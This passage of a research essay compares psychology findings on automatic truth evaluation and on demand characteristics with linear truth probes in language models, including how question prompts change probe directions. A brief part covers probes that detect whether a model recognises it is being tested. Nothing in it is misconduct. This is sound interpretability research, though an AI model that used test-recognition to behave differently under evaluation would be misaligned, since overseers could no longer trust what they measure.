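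Wiswede and colleagues used true and false sentences, both affirmative and negated, such as "Milk is white" and "Saturn is not a planet". All participants read sentences and responded to the words "true" and "false". These trials were mixed with others that differed between two groups. One group had to decide whether sentences were true, which was meant to induce an evaluative mindset, and the other had to compare sentences with each other.

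Only the group that made true/false decisions showed a compatibility effect. Only this group's brain responses differed by truth, with a larger negative voltage after false sentences than after true ones between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word appeared. A poor fit between the words raised the N400 in both groups, so the people comparing sentences were still processing what the words meant. Wiswede and colleagues call truth evaluation "conditionally automatic". By this they mean that people evaluate truth even on trials that don't require it, but only if the wider task has put them in a mindset of judging truth.

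The comparison group believed that milk was white, but neither measure showed it. This matters for interpreting truth probes because it makes a missing truth signal weak evidence of a missing belief. In the other group, the signal depended on the task, but people presumably still used what they already knew to tell true sentences from false ones.

Müller and Rothermund (2019) show in *The Propositional Evaluation Paradigm* that such a signal can carry information about personal beliefs. They used statements for and against refugees instead of simple facts, and again mixed in trials that required a truth judgement. The 82 participants responded faster to "true" after favourable statements and to "false" after unfavourable ones. The size of this difference correlated at 0.37 with each person's answers to a questionnaire containing the same statements. It was a noisy measure of individual beliefs,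 though, and once the questionnaire answers were known, it did not improve predictions of how people intended to act.

An evaluative mindset may also produce these effects simply because participants were preparing to be asked about truth. Of the 132 trials, 30 required a truth judgement, and participants learned which ones only after reading the sentence. Anyone who wanted to answer quickly therefore had good reason to judge every sentence, including those on the other 102 trials, where the judgement looks automatic.

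### Why the results conflict

Later experiments count against the strongest version of Wiswede and colleagues' conclusion. Isberner and Richter (2014), in *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?*, found evidence that people checked truth even when the task did not encourage it, as long as the task required them to process meaning. Abendroth, Nauroth and colleagues (2022), in *Non-strategic detection of identity-threatening information*, found a similar effect in 77 psychology students. They read sentences such as "Psychologists often live in cities" and "Psychologists do not like coffee", then saw the word "True" or "False" and pressed the matching key. Some filler trials asked whether the sentence described an action, which requires understanding but no judgement of truth. The students were still slower to respond to "True" after false sentences.

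This resembles Wiswede and colleagues' comparison condition but has the opposite result, and the filler tasks may explain the difference. It is hard to tell whether a sentence describes an action without working out what it says, but people may be able to compare two sentences just by checking their words. The N400 in the comparison group shows that word meanings registered, but Fischler's results show that an N400 can occur without the reader working out whether the whole sentence is true. If so, the comparison group had no truth effect because they never fully worked out what the sentences said, rather than because they lacked an evaluative mindset. That seems the most plausible way to reconcile the findings. A direct test would need a comparison task that people cannot do by matching words.

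Negation may have contributed too. Half of Wiswede and colleagues' sentences contained a "not", and people seem to need extra time to take one into account. In an experiment by Lüdtke and colleagues (2008), people read a negated sentence and then saw a picture. When the picture followed after 300 milliseconds, the N400 depended on whether the picture matched the words, ignoring the "not", but after 1,500 milliseconds it depended on whether the sentence was true of the picture. If readers make this extra effort only when they have a reason to, an experiment with many negated sentences will find less unprompted checking than one without them.

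The objection that a spelling decision encourages evaluation is harder to assess. Wiswede and colleagues' results suggest that the response labels alone do not produce the effect, since the comparison group also responded to "true" and "false" and did not show it. But deciding that a spelling is correct, unlike recognising the word "true", involves judging whether something is right.

Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, partly avoided this problem by asking for a judgement of colour. They used claims on disputed topics such as biofuels, vegan diets and psychotherapy, and recorded which side each participant favoured, so they could vary a claim's truth separately from its fit with the reader's beliefs. Among 84 people, "yes" responses to the colour question were slower for false claims that went against the reader's beliefs, but did not differ significantly between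 true and false claims that fitted those beliefs. An experiment with 226 people found the same pattern after controlling for what each reader knew about the topic.

How well the words fit together cannot easily explain this result. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's current demand for fuel, and its words fit together well. The result also suggests that the interference depends on what the reader believes, not only on whether the claim is true. When participants in an earlier experiment were asked to judge whether the claims were true, both their beliefs and the facts influenced their answers. They judged 86% of true claims and 56% of false ones to be true when the claims fitted their beliefs, compared with 58% and 37% when the claims didn't.

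Even so, things other than disbelief can also slow affirmative responses. Abendroth, Nauroth and colleagues included sentences that threatened the students' image of their profession, such as "Psychologists are very unpopular". In a preliminary study, ten other students had judged these true 44% of the time, compared with 46% for harmless sentences. Yet the participants were slower to respond to "True" after the threatening ones. Abendroth and colleagues infer that people detect threats to their identity by much the same process as falsehoods. A simpler possibility is that an unpleasant sentence slows any positive response, particularly as the German word on the screen was "Richtig", which also means "right". In that case, some of the slowing after false sentences could come from a general negative reaction too.

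Evidence also suggests that people retrieve relevant knowledge without being asked, but need more than this knowledge to judge whether a sentence is true. In *The Truth Before and After*, Nieuwland (2015) used sentences about whether getting a mortgage was easier or harder before or after the global economic crisis. False sentences with "after" produced a larger N400 than true ones, whether or not readers had to verify them, but false sentences with "before" did not, although people judged them just as accurately. Readers apparently retrieved what they knew about the outcome of the crisis before working out which period the sentence described.

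On the whole, the evidence suggests that people who read for meaning notice clear conflicts with their beliefs, even when truth is irrelevant to their task. An instruction to judge truth seems to make their evaluation more thorough or consistent, and may be necessary when the sentence is complicated or the reader is focused on something else. Richter and Rapp, introducing a collection of studies on the subject, likewise allow that instructions can enhance evaluation that also happens routinely. The two groups in Wiswede and colleagues' experiment may therefore have differed in how thoroughly they evaluated the sentences, and not only in whether they did.

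### Judging silently is still a task

One way to test whether people judge truth without being asked is to record their brain activity while asking for no response. Herbert and Kübler (2011) did this in *Dogs Cannot Bark*, playing negated sentences to 18 people. Some sentences were true ("dogs cannot speak") and others were false ("dogs cannot bark"). Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word began, false sentences produced a larger negative voltage at the front of the head and a larger positive one further back. Each effect appeared in 16 of the 18 people.

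If the brain responses had depended on word fit, they would have shown the opposite pattern, because "dogs" goes with "bark" better than with "speak". They therefore depended on the truth of the whole sentence, including its negation. But Herbert and Kübler had told participants to judge silently whether each sentence was true. Participants didn't have to press a key, but they still had the task set of judging truth, so the experiment cannot show that people judge truth without being asked.

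Herbert and Kübler themselves draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that evaluating a negated statement is demanding, requires conscious processing and cannot happen automatically. Their experiment doesn't establish this either. Everyone received the same instruction and had a 1.5-second pause between the negation and the word that settled the truth of the sentence. Without conditions that left out the instruction or the pause, they couldn't tell whether either was necessary. Their results do show that a person can evaluate a sentence without any visible sign of doing so. Likewise, a language model that gives no verdict may have received a prompt that calls for one.

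### Decoding a task from a brain scan

Researchers have also looked for task sets in the brain, using a method similar to the one used for truth probes. A participant in a scanner applies one of two rules to the same stimuli, for instance pressing the left key for a shape under rule A and the right key under rule B. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers train a classifier to identify the rule from the pattern across voxels in some of the trials, then test it on the others. If its accuracy is reliably above chance in a brain region, they may conclude that the region represents the rule.

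Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in Multivariate Pattern Analysis*, describe how this conclusion can go wrong. Suppose one person finds rule A harder and takes longer over it, while another finds rule B harder. Suppose also that a region simply becomes more active the longer someone works on a trial. In this invented example, the region contains no information about the rule beyond its effect on response time:

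| | Extra response time under rule A | Extra activity under rule A | Accuracy in decoding the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +100 ms | +1 | 70% |
| Ben | −100 ms | −1 | 70% |
| Average | 0 ms | 0 | 70% |

A conventional analysis averages the differences in activity across people, so Anna's and Ben's cancel out and the region shows no effect of the rule. But a classifier's accuracy does not depend on the direction of the difference. The classifier learns that high activity means rule A for Anna and rule B for Ben, so it succeeds with both. Making the two rules equally difficult on average does not solve the problem, because the classifier can still succeed if each person finds one of them harder.

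Todd and colleagues demonstrated this with their own scans. Standard decoding appeared to find the rules in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and control, where the conventional analysis found nothing. They then estimated how much of each voxel's activity response time could explain, subtracted that part, and decoded the rules from what remained:

activity = a + b × (response time) + remainder

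The decoding result disappeared after the correction for response time. The prefrontal cortex may still carry information about rules, because the correction can also remove a real effect. If applying a rule involves extra steps that take time, the activity behind those steps will vary with response time, and the subtraction will remove some of it. But the classifier's original accuracy was no longer evidence that it had decoded the rule.

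Refitted truth probes share part of this weakness, because they could rely on the difficulty of the statements under one prompt and on their truth under another. The effect of such confounds varies between datasets. In *Coping with Confounds in Multivoxel Pattern Analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) corrected their own scans for response time and could still decode the rules almost as well as before.

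## Demand characteristics: when the experiment suggests the answer

Besides following instructions, participants wonder what a study is for, and they may act on what they conclude. Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, argued that experimenters can mistake the resulting behaviour for the effect of a treatment. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he called all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to participants "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the experimenter expects some change.

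### What participants will do for an experiment

Orne wanted to know whether hypnosis gives a hypnotist unusual control over people, so he needed a task that people would normally refuse or soon abandon, but he had great difficulty finding one. In one attempt, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up while the participants were still working. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still tended to continue for several hours, and afterwards they explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar.

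In a simpler demonstration, an experimenter asked people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had already agreed to do the experimenter a favour typically asked "Why?", while those who had already agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

These demonstrations were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they show obedience more clearly than inference. The endurance explanation suggests that people supply a purpose when they can't see one, but the participants may have thought of it only when asked. An earlier hypnosis study of Orne's is more relevant, because the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. But some of them might have worked out the hypothesis by noticing their own behaviour.

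Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed and to be a "good subject". They often asked him afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. He thought they were largely unaware of this motive, and that very obvious cues can backfire because they also want to be honest.

*Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes an experiment by Orne and Gustafson which suggests that demand characteristics can also affect responses people don't deliberately control. One group read that only psychopaths and habitual liars can beat a lie detector, which gave them a reason to hope it would catch them. Another group read that highly intelligent and mature people can beat it. Each participant drew a card and kept its number secret while a recording went through the possible numbers and a machine measured the skin's electrical response.

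The groups did not differ on the first round. The experimenter then told a random half of each group that the machine had found their number, and led the other half to believe they had fooled it. On the second round, the secret number produced larger skin responses in people who had not got the result they hoped for, so the same feedback had opposite effects depending on what participants believed about lie detectors. Measuring something inside a subject, instead of recording what the subject says, does not remove the influence of the experimental setting. The setting may also influence the results when researchers use truth probes to get past a model's stated answers.

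### Sensory deprivation without the deprivation

Early studies of sensory deprivation reported that people who spent long periods with little to see or hear began to hallucinate. Orne noticed that the most dramatic effects typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through a study, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. Lack of stimulation alone doesn't easily explain why they would appear after a little over five hours in one case and two weeks in the other.

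Orne and Scheibe (1964) therefore kept the trappings of these studies but left out the deprivation. Every participant spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water, a sandwich and optional arithmetic. The experimental group first had a physical examination, gave a medical history and signed a release form. They saw a tray of syringes and emergency drugs, and the experimenter asked them to report anything strange they saw, heard or smelled. They could also press a red "panic button" to get out immediately. The 10 people in the control group were told they were controls for a sensory-deprivation study, and they had no button.

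Both groups took the same tests before and after the four hours. Of the 14 outcomes the researchers could quantify, 13 differed in the predicted direction. Six differences were significant at the 10% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. A combined test of all the measures gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.001.

The control group also had demand characteristics, because people who know they are controls may try to seem unaffected. The study therefore compares two sets of expectations and cannot show how people would behave with none. Orne acknowledged that it also does not show what real sensory deprivation does. But it does show that the release forms and panic buttons could have produced many of the earlier findings.

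### Orne's quasi-controls

Orne thought that every experiment has demand characteristics, so he proposed three methods for studying them, which he called quasi-controls. An ordinary control group goes through the same procedure without the treatment, whereas people in a quasi-control help the researcher work out what the procedure suggests.

The most direct method is to ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. Orne recommended starting with an open question and encouraging anyone who says "I don't know" to guess. He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide what they worked out so that their data will count, and experimenters avoid probing so that they won't have to replace participants. A good interview can reveal which cues people noticed, but not whether those cues changed their behaviour. Orne gave the example of people who take a large dose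 of sodium amytal, a sedative. Nearly everyone would fall asleep and later conclude, correctly, that they had taken a sleeping pill, so the drug's effect would have caused their belief about it.

A "non-experiment" avoids this problem. The researcher shows the equipment and instructions to people from the same population, explains the procedure, and asks them to respond as if they had gone through it. Because they never receive the treatment, they can't infer the hypothesis from how it affects them. When Orne tried this with sensory deprivation, the imagined results closely resembled the published ones.

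Such a match shows that real participants could have guessed what to do, but it doesn't show that they acted on a guess. For example, people who only imagine taking three sleeping capsules would probably do badly on a test of concentration, and so would people who had actually taken them. A mismatch is more informative, because if people who only hear about the procedure cannot predict the result, participants are less likely to have produced it to meet expectations.

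The most elaborate method uses simulators, participants who pretend to have received the treatment. The experimenter doesn't know who is pretending. In hypnosis research, the simulators are people who cannot be hypnotised, and Orne found that they could fool even well-trained hypnotists. If simulators behave like hypnotised people, the behaviour is not evidence of a special hypnotic state, although the state may still exist.

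Simulators can also reveal a flaw in an experiment when the two groups behave differently. Orne and his colleague Evans wanted to know what happens to hypnotised people when the hypnotist leaves. They staged a power cut during a session run by tape recorder, and the experimenter hurried out. Five of the six hypnotised participants came out of hypnosis only after some time, while five of the six simulators kept pretending for the full half hour. But the simulators had realised that the power cut was fake, because the overhead lights were still on and another machine was still running. The hypnotised participants might have noticed the same cues, so the difference between the groups is weaker evidence about hypnosis than it seems.

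The researchers then staged a more convincing power cut, in which every light and visible machine went off, and watched from hiding instead of through an obvious one-way mirror. This time five of the six simulators stopped pretending as soon as the experimenter left, while the hypnotised participants again took some time to come round. The simulators' behaviour was evidence that people believed the power cut, so it was reasonable to take the hypnotised group's behaviour at face value.

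People asked to simulate may become more suspicious than ordinary participants because their job is to deceive. None of these methods can prove that demand characteristics caused a result. To show that, researchers have to vary the cues. Orne cites an experiment by Ross and colleagues (1962) that used amphetamine, the sedative chloral hydrate and a placebo. The researchers combined each substance with a description of amphetamine's effects, a description of the sedative's effects, or no sign that the person was receiving a drug. Testing all nine combinations let them separate the effect of the substance from that of the description, and they found that each effect depended on the other.

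### How large the effects are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact and Heterogeneity of Explicit Demand Characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied such cues. On average, the cues moved responses slightly towards the hypothesis. The effect was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31) in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation.

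The effects varied much more than that interval suggests. The standard deviation was 0.28 between studies and 0.18 between results within a study, which combine to give

√(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33

The average effect is 0.21, but the published prediction interval, which accounts for both the variation in true effects and uncertainty in the average, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. In a new experiment, a cue could therefore cause a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate shift away from it. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of them are negative. The small average is therefore weak evidence that a cue had little effect in a particular experiment.

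The meta-analysis does not establish why the effects occur. Some participants may comply deliberately, while others may come to feel what they expect to feel, and the size and spread of the results fit either explanation. Coles and colleagues call for further tests of the proposed mechanisms. The studies used explicit cues, so the average effect may not apply to subtler ones. Orne suspected that the strongest cues convey the experiment's purpose "effectively but not obviously".

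Recent experiments show that knowing the hypothesis is not enough to change behaviour. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested 2,252 people on a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards groups. In the game, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual, others that they expected them to give less, and a control group read neither:

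| Cue | Thought the hypothesis was generous giving | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to give more | 57% | 35 cents |
| No cue | 14% | 32 cents |
| Expected to give less | 7% | 31 cents |

The cues clearly changed what people believed about the study, but the differences in giving were not statistically significant. Across the three experiments, cues towards a higher response had a pooled effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.17. This is compatible with a small effect and doesn't clearly contradict the meta-analysis, which found weaker effects online than in person. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and also concludes that the likely impact in economic experiments is limited.

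Stronger wording can have a larger effect. In earlier online games that Woodley and colleagues describe, telling participants that they would do the researchers a favour by acting a certain way shifted their behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Another team used the same kind of wording in other games and found much smaller and less consistent effects. Such a request is close to an instruction, and Orne remarked that showing that participants do as they are told would prove little.

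### What carries over to a language model

Demand characteristics are easy to confuse with task sets. The question "Is the following correct?" sets the task of judging truth without favouring either answer. If the user adds that she doubts the statement, the prompt also hints at the answer she expects. According to the 2012 review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne later broadened his definition to cover all the cues and mutual expectations in a social setting. His original definition, which covered implied preferences but not explicit instructions, is more useful for prompts because it separates a hint about the answer from a request to judge.

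Task demands, unlike demand characteristics, are the difficulty a test's format adds beyond the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, found that more demanding formats lowered models' scores, especially those of smaller models. A model may be able to say where Paris is and still fail a question that requires it to compare two statements and answer with a letter. In principle, task demands make answers less accurate, while demand characteristics push them in a particular direction. But a model that struggles with a task may also default to one answer, as OPT-6.7b did when it tended to answer "true" regardless of the statement. A skew toward one answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model responded to a cue.

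Orne wrote that demand characteristics are a problem only with "sentient and motivated organisms", since light rays do not guess the purpose of an experiment. A language model falls somewhere between light rays and such organisms. Its training could make it sensitive to the same cues even if it has no desire to help science. It learns to continue text in which people's answers often depend on what others expect, and many models receive further training to give answers that people approve of. The drop in accuracy that Zou and colleagues saw after adding a user's random guess is evidence that a hint can affect a probe, whatever the reason.

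Some parts of Orne's account depend on human motives, such as the fear of being disqualified and the tendency to lean the other way when a cue is too obvious. Applying those parts to models requires separate evidence. His basic concern about confounding does not depend on human motives. If a new prompt changes both the task and the hints about the answer, either could cause a change in the probe's score. It also helps to distinguish whether a model registers a cue from whether the cue affects its response, as Woodley and colleagues did with people.

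Some probes test only whether the model registers the cue. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes may detect that the model represents being tested, but they could also rely on wording and layout, which tend to differ between tests and ordinary requests. Even if a probe did detect that the model recognizes a test, it would not show that this recognition changes how the model represents the truth of a statement.

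## What changes when the model is asked to judge a statement

To test whether asking a model to judge a statement changes how it represents truth, researchers can keep the statements fixed and vary only the surrounding words. The earliest such tests used unsupervised probes, and their results seemed to conflict.

Burns and colleagues wrote 8 to 13 prompts for each dataset and measured how much accuracy varied between them. The standard deviation was 3.2 percentage points for their probe and 6.1 for the models' own calibrated answers. But they normally trained the probe on all of a dataset's prompts together, after subtracting each prompt's average activation, which removes constant shifts between prompts and favours a direction that works across wordings. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a probe trained on one prompt performs on another.

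Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They tried three templates on TruthfulQA. The default asked "True or false?", the second added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a "Professor Smith". In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, unsupervised probes did poorly with the default and better with the other two, though the differences were less systematic in other models. They argue that an instruction to read literally would not affect a method that detected knowledge. This standard seems too strict, because the instruction can change what a question means. Someone asked what happens if you break a mirror might reasonably answer "seven years' bad luck" if she thinks the question is about folklore.

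Their other results are harder to explain away. When they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They also proved a more general version of Levinstein and Herrmann's point that consistency doesn't single out truth. If h(q) is any yes-or-no property of a question q, coded as 1 or 0, a probe can set

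p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

and reach a loss of exactly zero. What the probe learns then depends on which property is most prominent, and the prompt can change that. Labelled training removes this particular problem, because the labels specify which property to look for. It doesn't guarantee that a labelled probe finds the same direction under every prompt.

### The same statements with and without a question

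Poulis and colleagues tested this with labelled probes in four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Their nine sets of statements, each half true and half false, range from simple recall to calculations with several steps:

| Set | Example, some shortened |
|---|---|
| City facts | Paris is in France |
| Negated city facts | Boston is not in Australia |
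| Two facts joined | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counts over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Munich, Dortmund |
| Counts over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Two counts over six cities | As above, with a count for each of two countries |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
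| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

False arithmetic statements miss the correct result by at most 10, so they don't look obviously wrong.

Besides the bare statements and "Is the following correct?", Poulis and colleagues used three other questions. One asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE". The other two began "Are you able to evaluate" and asked about either the truthfulness of a statement or the correctness of an arithmetic expression. Every question came before the statement, and the prompt always ended with "Answer:". The researchers centred the activations at the final token and trained a separate logistic probe for each template and layer.

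For simple city facts, the probe trained on bare statements was nearly perpendicular to the probe from every question, not only "Is the following correct?" But the probes from differently worded questions were highly aligned with each other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the models encode truth differently when they actively evaluate a statement than when they only read it.

The alignment between the question probes also helps rule out unstable fitting as an explanation. Each Llama 3.1 8B probe has 4,096 weights, but the city set has only 1,116 training statements, so different fits could produce very different directions. If they did, the question probes would not agree so well. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096).

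Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured stability more directly, though for probes meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. He built each direction by subtracting activations for ordinary-looking prompts from those for prompts that announced an evaluation, with the same task text in both. Two directions built from the same wording but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When he changed the wording, the similarity fell to 0.37. The low similarities that Poulis and colleagues found are more surprising, because their true and false statements share the same prompt, so the wording can change the direction only by changing how the model processes the statements. In Noël's design, the wording differs between the two classes and so enters the direction directly.

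### Different directions can still give the same ranking

A probe trained on bare statements fails at some layers when a question precedes the statement, but less widely than the perpendicular directions might suggest. On arithmetic, the frozen probe lost much of its performance at the layers where truth first became readable in bare statements. The gap narrowed in later layers, where truth also became readable in statements preceded by a question. The harder factual sets showed similar losses. On plain and negated city facts, though, performance dropped at only a few layers and then recovered.

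Low similarity and good transfer are compatible, because a question can add a second signal on another axis and leave the first in place. How well a frozen probe works then depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution within each class, with spread σ, and the true and false averages are a distance Δ apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Averages 8 spreads apart give an AUROC of essentially 1. If a question made the scores eight times as variable without moving the averages, the AUROC would fall to 0.76. A frozen probe can therefore lose accuracy because its signal has gone or because other variation has drowned it out.

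*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting frozen and refitted probes side by side before treating a difference between refitted ones as a change in representation. Poulis and colleagues did both. For simple facts, their transfer results suggest that much of the truth signal remains in most layers when the model is asked a question, although the cosines alone would make it look as if the question had replaced that signal.

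Other work supports this for simple facts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on statements in Llama 3.1 8B generalized to question-answering tasks. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes depend on something the model learned in training, which could be either stored beliefs or a habit of evaluating statements.

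The choice of layer can distort all these comparisons. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B because true and false statements were most clearly separated there relative to the variation within each class. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer by this measure depended on the task. At layer 12, a general truth direction and one that reverses for negated statements each accounted for about a third of the truth-related variation, and by layer 16 the general one dominated. If we compare prompts at a single layer, we could mistake a difference in the layer at which a representation appears for a difference in what the model represents.

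### Asking makes arithmetic and facts look more alike

The most striking effect of the questions was that probes transferred better between subjects. With bare statements, probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to facts. With the question "Is the following correct?" added, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B reached AUROC scores of 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simplest factual sets. Probes trained on the two harder arithmetic sets transferred almost as well.

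One would expect this if the model forms a common verdict when asked, but also if it is preparing a common answer. Under the question, "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France" both call for a "yes", and by layer 25 of 32 the model could already be forming that answer. None of the templates reversed the link between truth and "yes", for instance by asking whether a statement was incorrect. A probe for truth and a probe for the coming "yes" would therefore give the same results.

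The benefit also depended on the model and the question. In the Gemma models, transfer improved most clearly from the counting sets to simple facts. The question about arithmetic expressions gave weaker transfer to facts than the other questions did, perhaps because it makes little sense for a statement about Paris. No question helped probes transfer to the harder counts. A probe trained on counts over two cities reached an AUROC close to 1 on its own set but only about 0.6 on counts over five cities. The two-city set may not require counting, because the model can check whether both cities are in the country. Once a list had three cities, even probes trained on such lists did much worse.

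Asking a model for a judgement therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can read one. Poulis and colleagues suspect that truth directions are limited to statements a model can check mainly by retrieving facts. But they don't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it isn't clear whether the models could do the counting. If a model can't work out how many cities are in Germany, there is no correct verdict for a probe to find.

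### What the control prompts rule out

Asking the model to judge a statement also adds words to the prompt, and the probe then reads the "Answer:" at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the statement. Poulis and colleagues therefore tested two more prompts, each as long as the one asking whether the statement is correct and each ending in "Answer:". One opened with the meaningless "Green table running bright." and the other with "Read the following sentence."

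Truth became readable at much the same layers with the meaningless opening as in bare statements, but at later layers with a real question for arithmetic and the harder factual sets. So neither the extra words nor the new final token explains the delay. The instruction to read also changed the pattern across layers, but it did not produce the same transfer between tasks as the request for a judgement. Asking about correctness therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of giving the model an instruction.

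The controls are less informative about the perpendicular directions. Poulis and colleagues report how well the control probes ranked statements at each layer and how they transferred between tasks, but not their cosine similarities with the other probes. Since all the questions end in "Answer:", part of the alignment between the question probes could come from reading the same final token. Comparing bare statements with the "Green table" prompt would help settle this, as would reading a questioned prompt at the end of the statement, before "Answer:" appears.

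The question "Are you able to evaluate the truthfulness of the following statement?" is literally about the model's abilities, so the answer could be "yes" whether or not the statement is true. But people often use such questions as requests, as in "Can you pass the salt?", and the model may treat this one as a request for a verdict. The directions from this template are closely aligned with those from the direct questions, which fits that interpretation. But if the model answered "yes" to true and false statements alike while the probe still separated them, the probe couldn't simply be detecting the answer the model was about to give. The models' answers to this template would distinguish the two cases, but Poulis and colleagues don't report them.

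### Truth that has to be worked out

A model may have learned that Paris is in France, but it probably hasn't stored a belief about whether 13 + 71 = 84. To judge that statement, it must compute the sum and compare it with the number given. If a probe can read the truth of such a statement when the prompt doesn't ask for a judgment, the model has probably done something like this anyway.

There is good evidence that models can represent the information needed to judge a statement. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave models three-digit additions and found that simple probes could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Another probe predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy. The models were asked only to add, so they can represent the correct sum without being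 asked to judge a statement.

A model can have both numbers available without comparing them, though. Suppose an activation encoded the correct sum s and the stated result r separately. The statement would be true when r = s, but no weighted sum of r and s is high exactly when they match. For example, a probe that scored r − s would place results that are too low at one end, those that are too high at the other, and correct ones in the middle. A linear probe that reads truth well therefore suggests that the model has already compared the two numbers, or at least registered a mismatch.

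In Llama 3.1 8B, activations did distinguish true from false one-step sums even when the prompt didn't ask whether the sums were correct. This signal may have come from prediction instead of judgement. After "37 + 15 =", the model is already predicting the next number, so 53 would be unexpected. Its activations could reflect this mismatch without representing the statement as false. A probe trained on sums might then carry over poorly to facts, as the bare-statement probes did.

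*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests that checking a result and calculating it are partly separate processes. It traces error detection in simple arithmetic problems to "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers. These attention heads, which move information between tokens, check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. Most of the calculation happens in higher layers, so the check can take place before the model has fully encoded the correct result. Poulis and colleagues' items are single equations such as 13 + 71 = 84, which contain no repeated number to match, so this shortcut can't solve them. Still, asking a model to check arithmetic evidently doesn't ensure that it uses the calculation it would use to produce an answer.

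### Three explanations

In the simplest version of the stored-belief reading, asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction in which the model represents truth, but not the information represented. Suppose t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and d is the truth direction for bare statements. The truth-related part of an activation is then t × d without a question and t × R(d) with one, where R is a rotation. The rotation might occur because different layers or final tokens use the same information in different forms.

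If the truth direction simply rotated until its cosine with the original was 0.1, and the spread stayed the same, the gap between true and false along a frozen probe would shrink to a tenth. Classes that were 8 standard deviations apart would end up 0.8 apart, and the AUROC would fall from almost 1 to 0.71. Frozen probes transfer well on simple facts, which is evidence against a nearly perpendicular rotation unless the classes began extremely far apart. But logistic regression also adjusts to variation unrelated to truth, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular even if the truth direction has rotated much less.

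Another possibility is that the model registers some information about truth as it reads, then forms an additional verdict when asked a question. This would explain why facts and arithmetic look more alike when the model is asked about them. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who seem to notice clear falsehoods while reading but evaluate more thoroughly when told to judge. This account fits better than a stronger one in which the model computes a judgement only when the prompt calls for it, and bare statements carry no truth signal. The results for simple facts rule out the stronger account unless the bare-statement probes read something else, such as familiarity or surprise.

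The task itself may also affect a probe's score. If a question adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's scores shift together, and the model may appear to believe everything it reads. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a similar shift. Moving from raw text to chat format changed the offset of its probe's scores but not the direction, so the paper compares gaps between scores instead of their absolute values.

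However, a constant shift in activations cannot explain Poulis and colleagues' main results, because it leaves AUROC unchanged and they removed it by centring the activations before training. To rotate a truth direction, the task would have to affect true and false statements differently, for instance by changing how strongly the activations encode a verdict. That explanation is hard to distinguish from one in which the model judges the statement because the prompt asks it to.

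The explanations predict different results in their pure forms:

| Measurement | Same truth signal, rotated | Judgement made on request | Constant task shift |
|---|---|---|---|
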